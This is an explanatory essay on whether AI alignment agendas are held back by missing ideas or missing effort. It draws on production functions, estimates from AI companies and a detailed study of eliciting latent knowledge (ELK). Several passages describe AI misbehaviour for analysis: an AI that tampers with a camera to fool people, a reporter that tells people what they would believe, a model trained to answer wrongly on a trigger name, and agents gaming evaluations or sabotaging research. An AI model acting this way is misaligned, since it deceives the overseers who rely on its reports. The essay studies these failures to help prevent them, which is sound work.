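# Why alignment researchers disagree about what limits progress on the same research agenda

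## What it means for a research agenda to have a binding constraint

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems that know more than the people supervising them. Much of their work falls into research agendas, each of which combines a stated problem with a programme of work meant to solve it. For example, the problem might be to find out what a model knows even when nobody can check its answers, and the programme would be the theorems, experiments and tools that a group plans to produce to solve it. Researchers who share an agenda often agree about the problem but disagree about why progress is slow. Some think that nobody has yet had the right idea. Others think that the ideas exist but the field lacks the people, computing power or experiments to work through them.

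Diagnoses of what limits progress in alignment as a whole can differ widely. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 Anthropic post about AI agents that run alignment experiments, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers" and that the field has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds that extra alignment researchers do not seem to add up to faster progress. Doubling the workforce should help a great deal if the Anthropic post is right, but rather little if Soares is.

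### Ideas, effort and the counterfactual test

In this dispute, an idea is a new concept, method or formulation of the problem. Effort means researcher time, compute (the processing power that experiments use), data, and human participants (people recruited to judge answers or take part in a study). An agenda is idea-limited if more researcher time or compute would achieve little until someone has a new idea. It is effort-limited if researchers know the next steps but lack the time, compute, data or participants to take them.

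Both labels make a claim about what would happen if something changed, which suggests a test. Raise one input, hold the rest fixed, and ask how much faster the agenda would move for the money. If $\Delta P$ is the extra progress over some period, $\Delta x_i$ the added amount of input $i$, and $c_i$ its price per unit, then the quantity to compare across inputs is

$$\frac{\Delta P}{c_i \, \Delta x_i}$$

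and the binding constraint is the input for which it is largest. The extra progress from one more unit of an input, before anyone divides by the price, is that input's marginal return.

The binding constraint on a research agenda depends partly on cost. A researcher can believe that one good concept would help an agenda more than a thousand extra processors and still sensibly buy the processors, because nobody knows whom to pay for the concept. A price change can also shift the constraint even if the science stays the same. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner put its cost at roughly $4 an hour in model usage, compared with the $150 an hour they pay human researchers. An hour of the agent's work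 may be worth less than an hour of a person's, but even if it were worth only a tenth as much, a dollar spent on labour would buy nearly four times as much progress as before.

Increasing one input while holding the others fixed is harder in practice than in theory. Researchers both produce ideas and carry them out, so we can't increase researcher time while keeping the supply of ideas completely fixed.

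### Growth diagnostics

In economics, a constraint on an optimisation problem is "binding" if relaxing it would improve the result. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, built a method for advising governments on this idea. They argued that some countries grew slowly after carrying out long lists of standard reforms in the 1990s because the reforms had removed real obstacles to growth but not the one that mattered most at the time. Rodrik writes in *Diagnostics Before Prescription* that not all constraints bind equally, so a practical strategy starts with the most serious.

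The formal version considers an economy with many distortions (taxes, market failures and so on), where $\tau_j$ is the size of distortion $j$ and $u$ is the welfare of the average person:

$$\frac{du}{d\tau_j} = -\lambda_j + \sum_i \lambda_i \, \frac{\partial(\mu^s_i - \mu^p_i)}{\partial \tau_j}$$

The term $\lambda_j$ is the direct gain from slightly reducing distortion $j$. The sum adds up the knock-on effects, which arise because changing one distortion alters the gap between what society ($\mu^s_i$) and private agents ($\mu^p_i$) gain from every other distorted activity $i$. These effects can cancel the gain or even turn it into a loss, and economists can rarely estimate them in advance. Hausmann and colleagues therefore advise targeting the distortion with the largest $\lambda$, since a large direct gain is less likely to be cancelled. That distortion need not be the largest one. For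 example, a very high tax on foreign borrowing may do a country almost no harm if its firms see little worth investing in.

They find the constraint by looking at what people will pay to get around it. Brazil and El Salvador both had low savings in the 1990s, but this constrained growth only in Brazil. Brazil's real overnight interest rate was above 30 percent in 1998, and foreign lenders demanded a premium of more than 12 percentage points, so borrowers were evidently desperate for funds. El Salvador had some of the lowest lending rates in Latin America, and its banks lent spare cash to firms in neighbouring countries. When emigrants began sending much more money home, investment there did not rise.

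Alignment research has no interest rate to show which input is scarce, but it has rough equivalents, such as posts that stay empty while money is available. MATS Research, which trains newcomers to AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They reported that organisations often could not take on junior researchers, even with funding, because too few senior people were free to supervise them. This suggests that senior supervision is scarcer than money. The evidence is thin because MATS Research describes it as a synthesis of interview impressions, and it concerns organisations rather than any single agenda.

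In *Constraints to growth*, the economist Mercer-Blackman objects that the method seldom yields priorities in practice, because an analyst can show that almost any issue is a major constraint in some context. This objection applies more strongly to alignment than to development economics, because economists can at least compare growth rates across countries, whereas alignment researchers have no agreed unit of progress.

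Binding constraints also change over time. The Dominican Republic grew quickly for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002 made its weak institutions the binding constraint. Wen and colleagues expect a similar shift in alignment, with the bottleneck moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations that automated researchers can optimise without gaming them. A diagnosis therefore needs a date, because an agenda that is "effort-limited" this year might not be after a year of abundant effort.

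### Three agendas

**Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK)** is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, even where people cannot check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates it with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system's predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the system picks a plan whose footage looks good to people. Some plans tamper with the camera so that the footage looks fine, but the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering to predict that footage. Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter" that answers questions from the predictor's own knowledge, but a reporter that says what a human viewer would believe can score just as well in training. *ARC's first technical report* describes the core task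 as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and found that simple classifiers reading the models' internal activations could usually recover the right answer.

**Scalable oversight** is the search for methods that let weaker supervisors judge or train systems more capable than themselves. In debate, one such method, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Researchers need a way to test these methods before strongly superhuman systems exist. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, developed one from a proposal by Ajeya Cotra called sandwiching. They choose a task on which the model knows more than ordinary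 participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts mark the results only at the end. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical.

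**Interpretability** is the study of a model's internal computations in terms people can understand. Studying single neurons works badly because many of them respond in several unrelated contexts, which researchers call polysemanticity. A paper on sparse autoencoders from the MATS programme describes one suspected cause, superposition, in which a network may represent more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature to a direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate those features. Research agendas can overlap. For example, ARC, where ELK began, now works on finding mechanistic explanations of neural networks and using them to detect misalignment, as its returning executive director explains in *Returning to ARC*.

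### Four claims under one word

People who call an agenda "bottlenecked" may mean that it lacks ideas, people able to come up with them, people to test them, or time for work that cannot be done in parallel. These shortages have different remedies, so conflating them does some harm.

If ideas are missing and might come from anywhere, it makes sense to advertise for them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed ELK strategies, and one announcement records 30 proposals from 25 people, with $70,000 going to 8 of them. The prizes evidently attracted proposals, but it is less clear whether they produced the missing idea. An ARC post on further approaches suggested by outsiders gives, for each approach, one or two counterexamples that the post's author thinks would break it.

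A prize does much less if only a few people can produce good ideas, since the same few would enter. The remedy would then be training, which is slow. The MATS Research interviews lend this some support, identifying "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions and scope projects without constant guidance, as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate.

Chen and colleagues say that human researcher time limits work on measurable failures such as deception and sycophancy, meaning that there are too few people to do the work. Someone has to propose a fix, run the experiment, and check that the fix generalises without damaging the model's other abilities. Wen and colleagues mostly mean this too, although "human researchers" could equally refer to people with ideas. They want to give well-specified problems to agents so that humans can work on vaguer, riskier ideas,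 which implies that good human judgement is also scarce.

Serial time differs from the other constraints because money cannot buy it directly. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because the factory must find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. In his model, effective research input equals whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the "parallelization technology" for dividing up work and recombining it. An agenda that needs one conceptual advance before anyone can state the next question would hit this limit early. Trammell thinks that a lack of research inputs has usually been the more important bottleneck, and says that the key parameter has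 barely been studied. If serial time binds, the useful responses are to start the slow parts early or to postpone the deadline.

### What hangs on the diagnosis

The most immediate consequence is for hiring. MATS Research distinguishes Iterators, who quickly run experiments within an established agenda, from Connectors, who create new research paradigms. The organisations it interviewed mostly want Iterators now. Most of the technical organisations expect Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over day-to-day execution. A programme that takes years to develop a researcher might therefore do badly if it trains for today's vacancies.

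Funders would back prizes, theorists and long fellowships with few deliverables if an agenda were limited by ideas, and would pay for engineers, processors and participants if it were limited by effort. The supply of participants can constrain oversight research. Bowman and colleagues hired ten people for their demonstration and had each group of five answer only 100 questions, prioritizing quality over quantity.

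The binding constraint probably matters most for how much cheap AI labour would help. Wen and colleagues ran their agents for about $22 an hour, including compute. At that price, an agenda limited by labour could progress very quickly, while one limited by concepts would gain little unless the agents supplied concepts too. The benefit also depends on whether anyone can judge the agents' work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that alignment contains many fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for judging the result and on which human judgement errs systematically, so even agents that aren't trying to sabotage the work would make errors that nobody catches. Chen and colleagues accept the distinction between fuzzy tasks and those with clear criteria, and name ELK and scalable oversight as hard to supervise. But some oversight problems can be made easier to judge.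 Wen and colleagues used a numerical score to measure progress on the small problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels.

Researchers reach different diagnoses partly because they apply the counterfactual test with different goals and assumptions. Someone who wants a worst-case guarantee, an argument that a method works for every case in a stated class, will count a hundred successful experiments as modest progress at best, while someone who wants a measured low failure rate on current models may count them as most of the work needed. Researchers also disagree about how mature the field is, and so about whether the next steps are clear enough for additional people to carry out. Some expect experiments to produce new concepts, while others expect them only to measure how well existing concepts work. Researchers may also disagree because each is accurately describing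 their own work, as when an engineer with forty unrun experiments sees a shortage of hours and a theorist whose last six proposals all met counterexamples sees a shortage of ideas.

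## When ideas and effort depend on each other

The counterfactual test raises one input and holds the rest fixed. But the effect of extra effort usually depends on how many ideas researchers have to work on, and the effect of a new idea depends on whether anyone has the time and compute to test it. An engineer with forty experiments left to run could use more compute today, but would have little use for it after running them all unless someone had thought of new ones. The diagnosis therefore depends on how we assume ideas and effort combine. An agenda may have one binding constraint, or every input may limit progress to some degree, in which case it is misleading to talk about "the" constraint.

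### Production functions

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine. This is a formula that gives the output for any amounts of the inputs. Let $I$ be an agenda's stock of usable ideas, $E$ the effort available to it, and $Y$ the progress it makes. Nobody can measure $I$ or $Y$ for a real alignment agenda, so the numbers below only illustrate the logic.

The simplest case is fixed proportions, also known as Leontief production:

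$$Y = \min(I, E)$$

Each idea needs a set amount of effort. Spare effort has nothing to work on, and spare ideas go untested.

Cobb-Douglas production is more forgiving:

$$Y = I^{\alpha} E^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on ideas. A 1 percent increase in ideas raises output by about $\alpha$ percent, however many ideas there already are. More of either input can make up for a shortage of the other, but progress stops if either is zero. With equal weights, an agenda with a quarter as many ideas needs four times the effort to progress at the same rate.

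Constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production includes both of these as special cases:

$$Y = \left(\alpha I^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\alpha) E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The new term, $\sigma$, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If effort becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to ideas, a group that wants the same progress at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of effort to ideas by about $\sigma$ percent. The formula approaches fixed proportions as $\sigma$ approaches 0 and becomes Cobb-Douglas at 1. As $\sigma$ grows without limit, the inputs become perfect substitutes, and output is their weighted sum. Economists call inputs complements when $\sigma$ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. The threshold matters because with complements, output cannot exceed a certain ceiling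 while one input stays fixed.

### A worked example

Take an agenda with one unit of ideas and four units of effort, and give the two inputs equal weight. Doubling one input while holding the other fixed has these effects:

| How the inputs combine | Output at the start | Gain from doubling effort | Gain from doubling ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions ($\sigma = 0$) | 1.0 | 0% | 100% |
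| CES with $\sigma = 0.5$ | 1.6 | 11% | 67% |
| Cobb-Douglas ($\sigma = 1$) | 2.0 | 41% | 41% |
| Perfect substitutes ($\sigma = \infty$) | 2.5 | 80% | 20% |

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and equal weights, the CES formula simplifies to $2IE/(I+E)$. Output starts at 8/5 and rises to 16/9 if effort doubles, or to 16/6 if ideas double.

Two researchers can therefore agree on how many people work on this agenda, how much compute those people have and how good their ideas are, but disagree about what limits progress. The one who thinks research needs ideas and effort in fixed proportions will call the agenda idea-limited, and the one who thinks they are interchangeable will call it effort-limited. It is implausible that ideas and effort are perfectly interchangeable in most research, but they might come close where researchers can try thousands of variants of a method without understanding in advance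 which will work.

Costs can again change which input is the binding constraint. At $\sigma = 0.5$, doubling ideas yields six times the gain from doubling effort. If doubling ideas also costs ten times as much, because it means years of fellowships for theorists, then effort gives more progress per dollar and is the binding constraint. If it costs only three times as much, ideas are the constraint. Under Cobb-Douglas, whichever input is cheaper to double always gives more progress per dollar in this example. Under fixed proportions, effort is never the better purchase, however cheap it is, because extra effort achieves nothing until someone has another idea. Whether the falling cost of AI research labour changes which input limits an agenda therefore depends heavily on $\sigma$.

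All four rows assume that doubling both inputs doubles progress, which may overestimate progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI systems doing AI research and includes a "stepping-on-toes" parameter to account for people working in parallel who may duplicate one another's work. Duplication could make an agenda look idea-limited when the actual problem is that many researchers are running the same experiment.

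### Does a single constraint exist?

People often call something "the bottleneck" to mean that nothing else will help until it is fixed, which is true in the worked example only under fixed proportions. At $\sigma = 0.5$, extra effort still helps a little. Under Cobb-Douglas, a given percentage increase in ideas produces the same percentage gain in progress however scarce ideas are. One could conclude that an agenda has a single constraint only if its inputs are strong complements, and that researchers should otherwise drop the phrase and estimate the return to each input.

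*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard result about firms that produce research at the lowest possible cost. Such a firm moves money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each buys the same amount of progress. If the binding constraint is the input with the highest return per dollar, a firm that spends perfectly has no binding constraint. Saying that an agenda has one therefore implies that its spending is out of balance. Either funders have misjudged what is useful, or they know what is scarce and can't easily buy it. For alignment ideas, the second explanation seems at least as likely as the first.

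A natural reply is that a funder with another million dollars can decide how to spend it by ranking theorists, engineers and compute by how much progress the money would buy today. This doesn't require a single constraint in the strict sense. Apart from ties, the ranking exists whether the inputs are complements or substitutes, and the funder can revise it next year. Hausmann and colleagues' growth diagnostics relies on the same kind of local ranking.

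This reply is right for ordinary grants, but it fails when an input changes a lot. Suppose an agenda has one unit of ideas and one of effort, again with equal weights. An extra 1 percent of effort then raises output by about half a percent, whether $\sigma$ is 0.5, 1 (Cobb-Douglas) or infinite (perfect substitutes). Now let AI agents multiply effort by 100. Output roughly doubles at $\sigma = 0.5$, but rises 10-fold under Cobb-Douglas and about 50-fold with perfect substitutes. So two researchers could agree about the value of the next hire and still disagree by a factor of 25 about how much AI agents would raise the agenda's output.

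Even small differences in $\sigma$ can matter at this scale. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is a research note on whether AI could rapidly accelerate AI research without more hardware. One of its tables shows how much faster progress could become with unlimited research labour and fixed compute, if the two start in balance with equal weights. In terms of $\sigma$, the limit is 2 times at 0.5, 4 times at about 0.67, and 32 times at about 0.83, while Cobb-Douglas has no limit. If one input is more plentiful at the start, the limit on gains from adding more of it is lower. In the worked example with four units of effort and one of ideas, unlimited effort at $\sigma = 0.5$ would raise output by only 25 percent, while unlimited ideas would raise it fivefold.

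### Experiments that produce ideas

So far ideas and effort have been separate inputs. In practice, researchers get some of their ideas from running experiments, and an idea is often what makes an experiment worth running. The formulas already include the effect of ideas on the value of experiments, because a larger stock of ideas raises the return to effort (except when the two are perfect substitutes), but they leave out how experiments produce ideas.

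Cunningham and colleagues offer a convenient way to include this dependence. They draw the inputs and outputs of AI research as a graph in which each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity it points to caused by a 1 percent change in the quantity it starts from. To find the total effect of an input, they multiply the elasticities along each path from the input to the output, then add up the results.

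This method can be applied to the agenda with four units of effort and one of ideas, at $\sigma = 0.5$. There, 1 percent more effort directly raises progress by 0.2 percent, and 1 percent more ideas raises it by 0.8 percent. If effort produces no ideas, the agenda looks clearly idea-limited. But suppose that 1 percent more experiments also leads researchers to 0.5 percent more ideas. The total effect of effort is then

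$$0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.6$$

which is three times the direct effect, and two-thirds of it comes through ideas. If experiments were productive enough that 1 percent more of them led to over 0.75 percent more ideas, then paying for effort would beat a direct 1 percent increase in ideas, even before considering costs.

So the counterfactual test gives 0.2 if ideas are held fixed and 0.6 if they can respond. I doubt researchers always notice which version they are using. The second is usually more relevant to a funder, because people who receive a grant for experiments will also think about the results. But the extra ideas may take years to appear, so a funder with a short deadline should give them less weight.

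### Constraints that move

Relaxing one constraint often makes another input the limit. In the example with fixed proportions, ideas limit progress until the agenda has four units of them. After that, only more effort helps.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes a similar effect for work done in stages. If a stage takes up a share $p$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by

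$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

In a ten-week alignment project, researchers might spend six weeks writing code and running experiments, and four weeks deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If AI agents do the coding and experiments ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 weeks, a little under half the time. Even with infinitely fast agents, it would still take four weeks. The tenfold speedup cuts coding and experiments from 60 percent of the project's time to 13 percent, so "we need more engineers" may have stopped being good advice.

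Sequential stages are also a reason to take the $\sigma = 0.5$ row seriously, because when the stages' times add up, their speeds combine exactly as in a CES function with an elasticity of 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues use the same structure for two computing processes whose costs add, where AI improves only one of them. If the processes are equally efficient, a 1 percent improvement in one raises overall efficiency by about 0.5 percent. Once the improved process is nine times as efficient as the other, a further 1 percent improvement raises overall efficiency by only about 0.1 percent. They call the result a "growth spurt" because progress accelerates for a while and then stalls unless AI also begins to improve the other process.

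In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model of production, a product's value depends on the quality of every step multiplied together, so one bad step can ruin good work everywhere else. The model is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a study needs a well-posed question, correct code, a sound experiment and a careful analysis. If the question is well posed half the time and each of the other steps independently succeeds 90 percent of the time, the study succeeds about 36 percent of the time. Raising the quality of the question to 90 percent brings this to about 66 percent. It also makes improvements to the other steps more valuable, as raising the code from 90 to 95 percent now adds 3.6 percentage points instead of 2. A researcher whose ideas improve therefore has more reason to hire a good engineer.

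The elasticity can also change over time, since people reorganise their work around whatever is plentiful. Forethought notes that long-run estimates tend to show labour and capital replacing each other more easily than short-run estimates do, and borrows a hypothesis from the economist Charles Jones to explain this. In the short run, a factory with twice as many workers still has the same machines. Given time, its owners can adopt a production process that uses more workers per machine. Similarly, if a theoretical alignment agenda suddenly gained a hundred engineers, most of their effort might be wasted in the first year, but researchers might then find a more experimental way to attack the same problem.

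An agenda may also have several routes to its goal. Forethought contrasts a "weakest link" view, in which a shortage of any input halts progress, with a "strongest link" view, in which one successful route is enough. Theorists who correctly see that a lack of ideas limits their own approach may be wrong to conclude that it limits the whole agenda, if someone else can reach the goal by a route that mostly needs compute.

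### Estimates from AI companies

Most of the evidence on $\sigma$ concerns labour and capital outside research. Forethought cites an estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing, but we can infer little about research from it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labour and compute replace each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024.

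They never measured research output. Their method infers $\sigma$ from how companies responded to prices, on the assumption that the companies chose the cheapest mix of inputs for the research they wanted to do. If $K$ is research compute, $H$ the number of staff, $w$ the wage and $r$ the price of compute, then

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

$\sigma$ measures how much companies increased their compute per employee as compute became cheaper relative to staff. A value near zero means that they barely changed the mix.

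Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate is $\sigma = 2.58$, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the underlying data. This would make labour and compute strong substitutes. If wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee.

The second version supposes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, not just raw compute, so each experiment costs more as those models grow. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labor and experiments are used in fixed proportions. The two versions give different results because compute became far cheaper relative to wages, while the price of a frontier-sized experiment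 rose faster than wages. Companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute throughout. This looks like substitution if the input is compute, since companies shifted spending toward the input that was getting relatively cheaper, but like complementarity if the input is experiments, since they spent a larger share on it even as its relative price rose.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong fraction would matter little if the true fraction were constant, but any change over time could distort both estimates. The assumption is a particular problem for the second version because it makes the number of frontier experiments constant in the data. The staff figures also include people in operations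 and product teams.

The baseline result is also more fragile than it looks. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, and most of them are. But when they changed how they calculated compute prices, the baseline estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is slightly on the complements side of 1 but not clearly different from it. They caution that it is unclear which version is right. The baseline has better data, but they point out that if it were correctly specified, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate, and the change was very large.

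Newer work has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive and give no new estimate of $\sigma$, but they do estimate how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research. In their model, progress would keep accelerating without more staff or compute if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capabilities, raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate for the period since early 2025 is 9 percent, based on a self-reported productivity gain that they think is probably too high, though they also expect the figure to be rising. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, two of the paper's co-authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and say the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming. *Efficiency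 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that research tasks are complements and leaves compute bottlenecks to future work.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suggest randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. Until someone runs this experiment, they treat a Cobb-Douglas production function as one baseline. They infer from the share of money that AI companies spend on compute that 1 percent more compute raises research input by about 0.67 percent. Under Cobb-Douglas, doubling compute alone would then raise research input by about 59 percent, and doubling labour alone would raise it by about 26 percent. Increasing either input would help considerably, so neither would be a strict bottleneck.

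### From AI companies to alignment agendas

We could not tell whether an alignment agenda is idea-limited even from a precise value of $\sigma$ for AI companies. Whitfill and Wu estimate how easily labour and compute substitute for each other, but the alignment dispute is about ideas and effort. Compute is part of effort, while labour supplies both effort and ideas. Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as uniform, so ten brilliant theorists count the same as ten competent engineers. Labour and compute could be easy to substitute for each other even in an agenda that needs a new concept before more of either would help.

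The method also relies on prices and on companies that respond to them. A company can see the rental price of a processor and roughly how much better its models have become. Alignment funders lack comparable signals for ideas, so they could spend badly for a long time without finding out. Cunningham and colleagues note that a firm's spending reveals what it believes about the value of each input even when the firm fails to minimise costs. Similarly, an alignment budget that goes mostly to engineers shows that funders expect engineering to be useful, but someone who thinks the agenda lacks ideas would dispute that expectation.

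The second version of the estimate makes sense if a company has to test its methods on models close in size to its largest one. Some alignment work also requires this, for example if a failure only appears in highly capable systems. But a theorist looking for a counterexample to an ELK proposal may need no compute, and the experiments with "quirky" models could proceed without training a new frontier model. The right elasticity probably differs between agendas, and between projects on the same agenda.

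Whitfill and Wu's data stop in 2024, and they assume that AI systems contributed nothing to research labour up to then. That assumption is clearly out of date. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. When compute can run AI researchers as well as experiments, labour and compute are much harder to distinguish.

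Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier alternative to randomised experiments: asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A manager who expects little from doubling either alone but a lot from doubling both is describing strong complements. Leaders of alignment agendas could answer the same questions, but asking them about twice the ideas would be harder, because ideas that nobody has had yet are difficult to imagine or count.

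## Whether eliciting latent knowledge needs new ideas or more experiments

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a good agenda for testing the claim that ideas are missing. In 2021, ARC set out what a solution would have to achieve and why its own attempts failed, then offered money to anyone who could do better. A year later, other researchers tried a version of the problem on real language models and got encouraging results. Judging by the theoretical work, ELK needs a new idea, but the experimental results suggest that it mostly needs more experiments.

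### Two reporters

The vault that Christiano and colleagues describe has too many sensors and actuators for people to follow most of the plans its AI system considers, so they judge each plan by its predicted footage. The reporter is a second output attached to the predictor's network, so it shares the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening. The obvious way to train the reporter is to collect scenes that people fully understand and reward it for matching their answers. People might understand these scenes because a weak AI system was running the vault and any tampering was crude. The hope is that the reporter will then also answer honestly about scenes that people do not understand.

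Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator takes what the predictor has inferred about the diamond and puts it in human terms. A human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state, $v$ what the person sees, and $y(v)$ the person's answer. The simulator computes $H(v) = y(v)$, so it matches every label by definition. The translator computes $T(z)$, the answer that the predictor's knowledge supports, which matches the label only when that knowledge and the person agree. On any set of examples that people label by watching,

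$$\text{error}(H) = 0 \le \text{error}(T)$$

The two reporters have equal error if all the labels are correct and the predictor knows the answers, but every human mistake favours the simulator. A million more labels of the same kind would not reverse this advantage, because the reporters give different answers on scenes that fool people, which viewers label wrongly.

A partial solution is to have a trusted person operate the vault while trying to fool another person, and to train the reporter on the operator's labels, because the operator knows about the tampering even if the viewer misses it. But the reporter could then simulate a more thorough viewer, one who checks for every trick a human operator might think of. Such a reporter would pass the new training and still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands.

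None of this shows that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that translation is the most natural way for a network to answer, since the predictor has already done the difficult inference, but they object that nobody can rule out a human simulator.

### The builder and the breaker

ARC's method is a game between two roles, which one researcher can play alone. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker looks for a situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. The situation only has to be possible. A proposal to penalise complicated reporters shows how a round works:

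1. The builder argues that a translator only has to define a few human concepts in terms of the predictor's state, while a simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world. A penalty on complexity should therefore favour the translator.
2. The breaker describes a test case. The predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities, but the predictor's net is enormous and tracks the world at the level of atoms.
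3. The builder says what a good reporter would do in this case. It would search the predictor's variables for the atoms that make up the diamond and check whether they are in the room.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training would prefer. The simulator's complexity depends only on the human's net, so it stays at some fixed level $h$. The translator's complexity $t(n)$ can grow with the size $n$ of the predictor's net. Both fit the labels perfectly, so training picks the simulator whenever $t(n) > h$.
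5. The builder can object that the case is implausible. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example with atoms isn't realistic, but they think that other mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect, so the proposal fails.

The builder might next penalise computation time, since a translator can reuse inferences the predictor has made. Christiano and colleagues find this more promising, because the breaker has to assume that simulating a person never requires very hard inference. Another proposal penalises reporters that rely on the end of the predictor's computation, where the finished video appears. The breaker responds with a robber who first rigs the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can compute what the human will believe before it computes whether the theft happens, so the fastest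 reporter is dishonest.

Under these rules, extra work mostly produces more failed proposals. One possible failure is enough to reject a strategy, however many situations it handles well, and the test gets harder as counterexamples accumulate. By early 2022, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features that a difficult case might have. A new proposal had to work in a world with all nine at once, or explain why some of them were impossible.

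Broken proposals still have some value because they show which assumptions a later strategy must avoid. ARC would also have counted it as a success to find a case that defeated every known strategy and undermined the intuition that ELK should be possible. A researcher playing the game can also reject many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one.

At first, ARC thought it had explored only a small fraction of the possible training strategies and that many people could contribute. Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent.

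### The contest as a test of added effort

ARC's *ELK prize results* records 197 proposals over January and February 2022, including 30 from the first round. ARC awarded $274,000 through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. It had reserved $50,000 for a proposal it had not already considered that either seemed promising enough or needed a new idea to break, but no entry received that much.

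ARC was pleased with the quality of the entries, and several contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and the entries converged more than it had expected. It grouped about 90 percent of them into fewer than twenty families and gave a counterexample or serious objection for each family.

A rough calculation shows how much this convergence matters. Suppose each new idea has a 2 percent chance of solving the problem (an invented figure). If 90 percent of the entries, about 177, had been independent ideas, the chance of at least one success would have been 97 percent. If they amounted to 17 ideas, and all versions of an idea succeeded or failed together, it would have been 29 percent. Recruiting more entrants therefore helps little if they propose the same 17 ideas.

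One prizewinning idea was to require the reporter to be continuous. Training could penalise sudden changes in its answers when the predictor's state has barely moved. For example, in a series of robberies, a thief raises a fake screen in front of the camera, faster each time, until it goes up between two frames and the camera doesn't record the movement. A translator gives nearly the same answers about the last two robberies, while a simulator switches from saying that the diamond is gone to saying that it is safe. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters the stored text but reverses its meaning, so an honest translator would also change its answer suddenly.

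The contest is decent evidence that worst-case ELK was limited by a lack of ideas, because a short, concentrated effort produced a lot of duplication and no solution. But many entrants were new to the problem and had only weeks to work on it, and one of ARC's main aims was to help such people understand it. The contest is therefore weaker evidence about what fifty researchers could do in five years. It also provides almost no evidence about experiments, because an entry could be judged without running any.

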